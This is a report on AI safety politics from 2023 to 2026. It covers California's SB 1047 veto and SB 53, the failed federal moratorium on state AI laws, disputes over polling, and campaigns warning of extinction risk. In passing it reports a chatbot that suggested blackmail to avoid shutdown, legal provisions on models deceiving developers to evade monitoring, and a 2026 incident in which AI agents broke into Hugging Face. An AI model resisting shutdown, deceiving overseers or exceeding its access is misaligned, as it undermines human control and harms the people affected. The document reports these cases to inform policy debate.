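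Repeating the warning might sustain such a gain, or it might bore and annoy people. Nyhan's 2021 article reports that the effects of corrections often seem to fade and fail to accumulate, which is discouraging. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) that the quality of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it. Neither work is about AI, and a warning that new incidents keep confirming could have a different effect from one that campaigners merely repeat.

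Opponents also answer back. Chong and Druckman found that competition between arguments changed their influence without eliminating it, so a campaign should expect to keep some of what it gains in an experiment, but not all. Engagious did test an opposing script, and it did badly. Participants did not believe its promises about health, longevity and food, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor". A well-funded opponent would drop those lines after one focus group. Some conservative men had already thought of a better argument themselves: if America regulates its own companies, nothing will bind China. (Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which is one answer to it.)

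Party cues are the hardest of the three to study, because a campaign can change how many people hear them. Suppose an experiment correctly finds that a warning raises Republican support for safety tests by seven points, but Republican leaders oppose the tests, and support falls by ten points among Republicans who hear about their leaders' opposition. If 30% of Republicans hear about it, the party's overall support falls by three points, leaving a net gain of four. If the campaign makes AI so prominent that 80% hear about it, support falls by eight points, leaving a net loss of one despite the warning's positive effect.

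## SB 1047 and the state-law moratorium: lawmaking while few voters watched

In 2024 and 2025, American lawmakers decided two fights over AI that few voters were following. California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Nine months later, the US Senate rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Most of the technology industry wanted both the veto and the moratorium, but got only the veto.

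In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) studied when business gets its way by examining the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a technical subject that hardly any voters follow. Business elites in the four countries generally got the rules they wanted, according to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book. Culpepper attributes this to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations. A legislator who must vote on shareholder rights will probably ask someone who understands them, and that person often works for a company.

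Companies can also win without lobbying. If a politician expects a rule to drive investment away, she may drop it before anyone complains. Pepper Culpepper of the Blavatnik School of Government calls this "structural power".

Culpepper calls all of this *quiet politics*. In *noisy politics*, many voters take a sustained interest, and politicians pay attention to them instead. Morgan and Ibsen's *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes him: "Business power goes down as political salience goes up".

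### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The June version of the bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The American Prospect reported in August that no known model had cost that much.

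Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2028, an outside auditor had to certify that the developer was complying. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30% after that.

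Legislators heard about extinction from the start. The committee's analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that losing control of AI could end in human extinction. The Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. Talk of extinction therefore did not deter California's legislators from supporting the bill, although the vote doesn't show whether it persuaded any of them.

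### Who lobbied

The bill's official sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic gave its support only after Wiener amended the bill to address many of its objections.

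When opponents could not stop the bill in the legislature, they turned to Governor Newsom. The American Prospect reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had attended in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, which funds startups, formally lobbied in California for the first time and also chose a lobbyist close to Newsom. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, published her own statement against it the next day.

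Three of the eight represented parts of Silicon Valley. Their largest contributors over their careers included AI companies, AI investors and software companies that belonged to groups opposing the bill. Together, these companies and investors gave them $4.2 million. That total includes gifts from the companies' employees, many of whom may live in these districts, so it doesn't distinguish the influence of money from ordinary attention to local employers.

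The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day. Only one senator had voted against the bill in the spring.

### The dispute over the polls

Both sides claimed public support. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, found 59% support for SB 1047 in July (*California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*) and 65% in a second survey (*Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*). The Chamber of Commerce then promoted a poll that found only 28% support (Rosenblatt 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*).

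Rosenblatt's poll told respondents that the bill would create an agency to determine how companies could develop AI, that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave the state. It gave no argument for the bill. In the preceding question, it had told them that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. Wiener called it a push poll, meaning an attempt to influence people under the guise of asking their opinion, and said it described "a made-up bill". The claim about small startups was certainly misleading, since few of them spend $100 million on training a model.

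AIPI's wording was fairer, but it also helped the bill. The question in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) included arguments from both sides, but described the bill as making developers liable if their models caused catastrophe and they "did not take appropriate precautions", and few people will defend a company that fails to take them.

To settle the argument, AIPI's director wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results. Another sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, asked voters nationwide whether Newsom should sign the bill and published the results in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

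| Poll (2024) | Respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | California voters | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, early August | California voters | 65% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 80% | Not given |
| AIPI, with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

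Support in the joint poll, which a critic helped word, was about as high as AIPI had found before, so the Chamber's poll looks like the outlier. But later questions in the joint poll show that this support was soft. The bill's supporters began with a 37-point lead. After respondents read longer arguments from both sides, 54% sided with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the poll listed well-known people and groups on each side, the split was 48% to 33%, a 15-point lead.

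The names seem to have affected Democrats most. Their support fell from 61% after the arguments to 50% after the names, while Republican support moved only from 46% to 47%. The list included Pelosi and the Democratic mayor of San Francisco as opponents of the bill and Musk as a supporter. This looks like the effect of party cues in the climate case, though the questions also differed in other ways.

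### The veto, and the law a year later

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and so could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when no one was using the model for anything risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

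Overriding the veto would have required 54 of the Assembly's 80 votes, six more than the bill had received. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener said the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, based on their report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the June 2024 version of SB 1047 with the September 2025 version of SB 53 described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

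| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train | Over $10^{26}$ operations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Duties before release | Assess the risk, add safeguards, and withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
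| Outside audits | From 2028 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's development cost, then 30% | $1 million |

SB 53 also covers only very large models, so Newsom's first objection can't be the whole reason he vetoed SB 1047. His complaint about strict standards better explains why he later signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to say what they are doing about catastrophic risk and lets them set their own standards.

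Wiener and his allies made major concessions to get the bill passed. The committee's list of changes made in response to opponents includes dropping audits and cutting the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have the main duties. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and other trade groups said they would oppose it unless it was amended further. Anthropic supported it. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0.

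SB 53 addresses some of the dangers that most concern people worried about extinction. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, and in some circumstances developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring. California returned to the subject of audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills that set out a framework for independent auditors of AI systems.

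### How the moratorium reached a vote

*Preemption* means that a federal rule overrides state laws or forbids states to make them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. Party leaders can hide a risky provision in a large bill like this, as Arnold's theory predicts. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it.

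A special Senate procedure protects budget bills from the filibuster but restricts what they may contain. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the commerce committee, led the effort to rewrite the moratorium to fit those rules, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. His version put federal internet grants at risk for states that regulated AI. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to that risk and also wanted to keep their own states' AI laws.

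In the last days of June, Cruz agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the moratorium, to halve it to five years and allow some laws that protected children and artists. Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes her fear that the provision would let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She and two other senators, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins, sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed it by 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July.

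Blackburn's three groups match much of the coalition behind her. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online appealed to legislators. The fear for creators had a local basis, since musicians are an important constituency in Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of their voices. Conservative populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, distrusted the technology companies.

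State officials had their own powers to defend. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* notes that many governors and attorneys general opposed the moratorium. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, called its defeat a "monumental win for Republican Governors", according to Sentinel Colorado. A governor who thinks AI is harmless could still object to losing control of her state's laws for ten years, so the coalition extended well beyond people worried about AI.

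### What 99 to 1 measures

The 98-vote margin makes senators' opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats and their allies 47. If all 47 wanted to remove the moratorium, they needed only four Republicans for a majority. Cruz said his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, though he may have been wrong.

Once defeat looked certain, a senator had little reason to go on record for a freeze that governors of both parties opposed. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and acknowledged that many colleagues would "prefer not to vote on this matter". The amendment had forced a separate vote on one clause of a huge bill, and opponents could cite that vote in an advertisement.

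The exception was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had announced two days earlier that he would not run again. His vote fits Bouton and colleagues' model of senators near an election if he privately favoured the moratorium. But other retiring senators, including Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, voted with the majority, and one vote can't establish a motive.

There appears to be no public count of calls or letters to senators about the moratorium, so it's hard to say how much pressure came from ordinary voters. The documented appeals came from governors, attorneys general, advocacy groups and bereaved parents. Cruz blamed "outside interests", and Cantwell spoke of state consumer protection laws in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Some senators may well have received many calls, but no one has shown that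 constituents caused the moratorium's defeat.

### Preemption after the vote

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and denied certain federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. Eight days later, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of advanced AI. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

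Pressure from the administration mattered even before a court ruled on the question. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary, with 69.5% of the vote. Defying the White House over AI did not end his career, though his win doesn't prove that Utah Republicans wanted the bill.

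The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law. Legislators replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before any court had decided the case.

Congress also returned to the subject with a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI.

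On 19 November, after Democrats had won control of Congress, Trahan proposed turning the ban into a *floor*, which would let states set stricter rules than the federal law but not weaker ones. If the federal law gave developers ten days to report a dangerous incident, for example, a state could keep a three-day deadline but not a 30-day one. Under the July text, a state could not add its own deadline at all.

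Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Industry still wanted one national standard. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). By the end of 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws.

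### Does quiet politics explain both results?

The veto of SB 1047 fits Culpepper's theory well. Opponents hired lobbyists with personal access to Governor Newsom, the only official who could still stop the bill. Newsom began the argument in his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which seems to reflect their structural power. Several researchers at those companies told The American Prospect that the threat to leave California was nonsense, because the law would have applied to anyone doing business in the state.

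The legislature's votes fit less well with the idea that business usually wins when few voters are watching. If that were the case here, the bill should have died in committee or barely passed. One reason it didn't may be that business wasn't the only source of expertise. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, helped write SB 1047, and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. A legislator who didn't understand AI could defer to these three as easily as to Google.

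Low public attention also helped a small group of safety advocates write SB 53 and get it passed. Its provision about AI models deceiving their developers became law without a mass campaign, and advocates did not have to convince most Californians that models might do this. If the issue had drawn more attention, legislators might have asked what voters thought of the provision, and party leaders might have taken sides. But few voters were watching the negotiations over fines and audits either, which helped industry weaken the bill.

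News From The States reports that the moratorium lost popularity with officials and advocacy groups as the debate went on, and then the industry lost. This is not clear support for Culpepper's theory, which is about public attention, because most of the attention here came from other powerful people. A senator will take calls from a governor of their own party even if voters aren't interested in AI. A rival explanation is that business wins until another organised group with equal access decides to fight, whether or not voters notice.

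The two explanations would predict different results if the public became alarmed but governors stayed out of it, which didn't happen in either case. The change to the FRONTIER Act in November 2026 doesn't show which explanation is right. Attention to AI had risen sharply since July, as the theory requires, but Democrats, who were more willing to let states regulate, had also just won the House.

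Later research treats the line between quiet and noisy politics as less fixed. Morgan and Ibsen report that salience is created by people, not inherent in an issue. Blackburn created some when she described a freeze on state laws as a threat to children and musicians.

### What congressional offices hear

First-hand accounts suggest that congressional staff had few settled opinions about AI in 2023 and little time to form them. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online discussion of meetings that year, describes staff as having something like 100 other priorities. One participant wrote that Congress "does not have cached takes on AI policy", meaning ready-made positions, and that many people there wanted to learn. The participant also worried that this openness might end if AI became a partisan issue.

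That was an opportunity for anyone who could explain the subject, including companies and campaign groups such as ControlAI, which later briefed legislators. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* points out that Congress no longer has the Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972 to give it technical advice. Congressional offices can therefore find industry estimates hard to check. Schruers' trade group, for example, calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

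Offices did get some independent help. Wagstaff (2026), a computer scientist who had worked for NASA, worked in the Senate for a year as one of six fellows in a "Rapid Response AI Cohort". She flew to Washington 15 days after her interview. Her duties included analysing AI bills and meeting constituents, companies and federal agencies about their concerns.

So constituents' views reached at least one office, but her account doesn't show whether they brought up AI on their own or how often. Punchbowl's survey found that in spring 2026 few senior staff expected AI to be a leading issue for voters. According to Rep. Dave Min's office, the law professor Spencer Overton told lawmakers at a private meeting that April that constituents expected lawmakers, not companies, to protect them. He may have been right, but the lawmakers were hearing this from an invited expert, not from voters at a town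 meeting.

### What 70% support is worth

AIPI tries to fill this gap with polls. It says politicians have an incentive to slow AI down because most voters want them to, but it concedes that AI is less salient than other topics, which undercuts much of the claim.

A rough calculation shows how weak the incentive can be. A legislator has $N$ voters in her district. Let $q$ be the chance that someone makes her vote on an AI bill an issue in the next election, $a$ the share of voters who would then decide by it, and $p$ the share of those who favour the bill. If she votes for it, her expected gain is

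$$V = q\,a\,N\,(2p-1).$$

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, the bill has a 5% chance of coming up, and 1% of voters would decide their vote by it. If 70% of those voters favour the bill, a legislator who supports it can expect a net gain of 20 votes.

Even those 20 votes depend on how her opponent describes the bill. After the joint poll named people on each side, 59% of respondents with an opinion sided with the bill's supporters, so she would gain about nine votes. In the Chamber's poll, the equivalent figure is 38%, so she would lose about 12. As with gun permits, she also can't assume that people whose vote would depend on the bill resemble everyone who answered the poll.

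The poll is more useful to her as reassurance. If she already wants to vote for a safety bill, she can take 70% support as a sign that most of her voters are unlikely to object, and she can show the number to nervous colleagues. The poll is much less useful for persuading someone who opposes the bill or who will not face these voters again. Newsom, for example, could not run for another term as governor when he vetoed SB 1047.

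The calculation is most sensitive to $q$ and $a$, which a campaign can change without raising support. If the legislator thought the bill had an even chance of coming up, the same 70% support would be worth 200 votes. If 5% of voters would also decide their vote by the bill, it would be worth 1,000.

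## Public campaigns on extinction risk, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, campaigners have tried to warn the public and legislators that AI could cause human extinction. They began with open letters and later added a bestselling book, paid videos, private briefings and street protests. They reached millions of people and helped bring about a bill in the British Parliament. It is harder to say how much of the alarm in 2026 they caused, because AI systems had begun to do alarming things by then.

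### Open letters and a book

OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, published a letter asking AI companies to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

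The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. By early November, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and governments had met at Bletchley Park in England and issued a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm. The timing suggests that the statement helped, but ChatGPT's sudden success had given governments a reason to act even without the statement.

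The attention did not last. Noah Wilson, who argues for a mass movement on AI safety, wrote roughly two years later that extinction had mostly dropped out of major media coverage. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, for example, journalists mostly covered it as a fight over who would run the company.

Campaigners tried again in the autumn of 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September and became a New York Times bestseller. In October, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed. The signatories included Steve Bannon, the former military chief Mike Mullen and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is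 an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

Signatures on a letter show that people with very different politics will publicly support its demand, but not that the letter changed anyone's mind, since most signers probably already agreed with it.

### Paying for an audience

ControlAI, a British nonprofit founded by Andrea Miotti, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million.

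ControlAI (2026) counts 14 such videos between December 2024 and January 2026, made with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. It describes its budget as small but gives no figure.

Sponsoring a creator also doesn't ensure that the creator agrees with the message. Hank Green, the host of SciShow, told the Inquirer that he took the different views seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

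FLI had funded 30 media projects and said on its application form that it planned to spend $100,000 a month. That is $1.2 million a year, about 1% of what Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC, had raised by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Some videos do very well without a sponsor. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI dangers, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views, but an opponent could use this kind of choice to call the whole subject sensational.

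Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare how much AI safety channels achieve per dollar. They multiplied the minutes people watched by their own ratings of the audience and the message, then divided by the cost. Good channels scored about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement.

These scores depend on disputed estimates. One creator replied that his short videos deserved 389, not the 18 Chen and Abramovitch had given them, because the pair had underestimated his audience and overstated his costs. They stood by their figure for costs. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* raises the more basic objection that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. The experiments with chatbots support this objection, since effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour.

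### Briefing legislators

ControlAI's staff also asked British politicians for private meetings, starting with no contacts in late 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026). About three full-time employees did this work. Roughly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters signed afterwards.

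The comparison below uses four of the nine campaigns that lgonza examined.

| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Time | Per year | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | Two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 87 | A referendum, to which it contributed |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | About 5.5 years | 45 | No law so far |
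| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | The Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI did well for a tiny group with an unfamiliar cause. But lgonza and a co-author belong to an organisation that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff. Both writers disclose this and invited criticism. Politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the idea than those who decline, so half of the other politicians would not necessarily sign.

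The signatories promised less than ControlAI wants. The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and mentions the risk of extinction, but it calls only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a politician could sign it and still oppose a ban.

In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. On 8 September, Sobel introduced what Miotti calls the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence.

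Private meetings gained supporters more efficiently than public pressure did. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates won five to ten signatures directly. Yet the two campaigns in the table that contributed to a major change, the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, also had wide public backing. The Big Ask got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs.

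In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress, about 3% of the total, and staff in more than 90 offices by May 2026. ControlAI says 30,000 people have used its email tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. If about 150,000 of these went to Congress and were spread evenly, each member's office received about 280 over 14 months, or about five a week. Staff might notice that many messages on one subject, but would probably not take them as a sign of widespread public anger.

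### Protests

PauseAI, an international group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, held its largest protest in London in February 2026. About 300 people came. StopAI, an American group, has used civil disobedience, including blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

The groups running these campaigns are small. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch had money only until the end of June 2026, and a supporter put its minimum costs at £100,000 a year. Protests can still reach people through news coverage, as when PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind made national headlines in 2025. But a few hundred protesters can't show a legislator that many voters care about AI.

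### Did the campaigns change public opinion?

Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The survey dates allow a rough comparison between the answers and the timing of the campaigns.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | Release of ChatGPT |
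| July–August 2023 | 52% | Release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement |
| August 2024 | 51% | Debate over SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | 50% | ControlAI's first briefings |

Concern rose by 14 points during the eight months in which the two letters of 2023 were published. But tens of millions of people also tried ChatGPT in that period, and reporters wrote about cheating students, lost jobs and Microsoft's erratic chatbot. The survey question also mentions neither extinction nor safety. Concern then stayed almost level for two years, which is evidence that it doesn't fall as soon as extinction leaves the headlines.

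Polls about extinction itself show no clear rise either. A 2023 Rethink Priorities survey cited by Wilson found that 22% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, while 72% worried about AI little or not at all. In Jain's mid-2026 poll, 27% called extinction likely, but an earlier YouGov poll that Wilson also cites found that 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. The questions differ so much that the figures could vary this way without any change in opinion.

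The Seismic Foundation surveyed over 10,000 people in five countries and reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Differences between the surveys may explain part of the drop, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that campaigns had been steadily raising this fear.

The importance of AI relative to other issues did rise, and Blue Rose Research found that it had grown faster than that of any other issue it tracked. The book, the superintelligence statement and most of the paid videos fall within that year or shortly before it, as do the data-centre disputes and a great deal of political spending by the industry. Axios credits that spending with making AI more visible to voters, so opponents of regulation may have helped the campaigners draw attention to the issue.

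David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. He and the campaigners both have reasons to exaggerate the campaigns' influence. Campaigners need donors, and the AI industry would rather blame outside agitators for its product's unpopularity.

A better test would be fairly cheap. ControlAI could invite a randomly chosen half of a list of legislators to meetings this year, then compare what the two halves say in public. It could also pay for advertisements in some randomly chosen towns and compare polls there with polls in the other towns. ControlAI contacted every British legislator, which makes sense if the danger is urgent but leaves no comparison group.

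### The hack and the resignation

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision) broke into Hugging Face. That same month, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". In early September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone.

American legislators reacted quickly. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that dozens promoted new proposals after years of little action. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, cited the hack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had already introduced a bill on 23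 July that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems.

Miotti credits Coxon's warning with getting lawmakers' attention. His account is persuasive because he had every reason to credit ControlAI instead. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Hindustan Times that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time, which also suggests that many of them had missed three years of letters.

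Given the timing, campaigns could have influenced some bills more than others. Sobel had worked with ControlAI on his amendment four months before the hack, so the hack can't explain why he took up the subject. Lieu had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. lgonza found no other sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI began work. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, by contrast, is about tracking and controlling agents, and the hack seems enough to explain it.

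*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bans proposed in both countries to fears that powerful systems will escape human control. Campaigners had described that danger for years, and by September they could cite the hack as a real case. It may have persuaded politicians partly because they had already heard what such an event might mean, but nobody has tested this.

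The attention also produced few immediate results. The House had only one week in session before its midterm election break, and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that legislation could not be rushed.

### Officials or the whole public?

Advocates of AI safety have argued since at least 2023 about whether they should be addressing the public at all.

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, favours talking to officials and experts over public campaigns. Its author fears that a public argument would divide voters for and against safety, probably by party, and that advocates could no longer work with one of the parties. The essay argues that governments already deal with some remote dangers, such as asteroids and biological weapons, without popular demand. It adds that persuading an official takes less time than changing public opinion, which matters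 if dangerous AI is close. The author concedes that AI was becoming political anyway, but thinks public campaigns could make this worse.

Other advocates worried in 2023 that the warnings had succeeded too early. If AI capable of causing extinction were still 20 years away, then by 2028 people would have had five years of useful products and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. Politicians who had backed the warnings would look foolish, and might not listen again when the danger was real. The obvious remedy is to say openly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive. The 2026 hack makes the early warnings look less foolish, but a few quiet years could bring the problem back.

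In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published shortly before the book in 2025, Leicht argues that a movement would be hard to steer. Good safety policy changes with the technology, but a movement needs a simple, lasting demand, so it would drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies. He also expects opponents to dismiss genuine public support as *astroturf*, meaning support that an organisation has manufactured. He recommends narrower groups that can speak credibly for particular people, such as the youth organisation Encode.

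Leicht's main example is the moratorium on state AI laws, which he believes senators rejected because opposition to it looked genuine. If he is right, groups that pay for campaigns risk making opposition look less genuine, which would undermine their best argument. But little of the documented pressure in that fight came from ordinary voters, so the example is weak evidence about how senators judge a popular movement.

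### The case for bluntness

Nate Soares, who leads the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that advocates lose people by hiding what they believe. He says that when speakers seem ashamed of the idea that AI could kill everyone, they encourage listeners to treat it as shameful. Soares recalls a dinner where his companions raised only mild worries, such as AI helping Iran with nuclear material, until the elected official at the table said he was more afraid of superintelligence wiping out humanity.

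Soares's other evidence is the response to the book. He and his co-author asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised it strongly while one gave a qualified statement. He admits that most elected officials declined to comment and that some praised the book privately but would not do so in public, so the response is better evidence of private agreement than of willingness to speak publicly.

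Soares had already disagreed about SB 1047 with a friend who helped write it. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial to survive. Soares thought it was too timid, because legislators who hear that everyone might die will be suspicious of a bill that mostly asks for annual reports. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* similarly argues that a moderate bill met fierce opposition anyway and gained nothing from its moderation.

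A year later, Newsom signed the weaker SB 53, which fits the friend's view better. Soares could reply that SB 53 passed because it did so little, and that a law too weak to prevent extinction is not a success.

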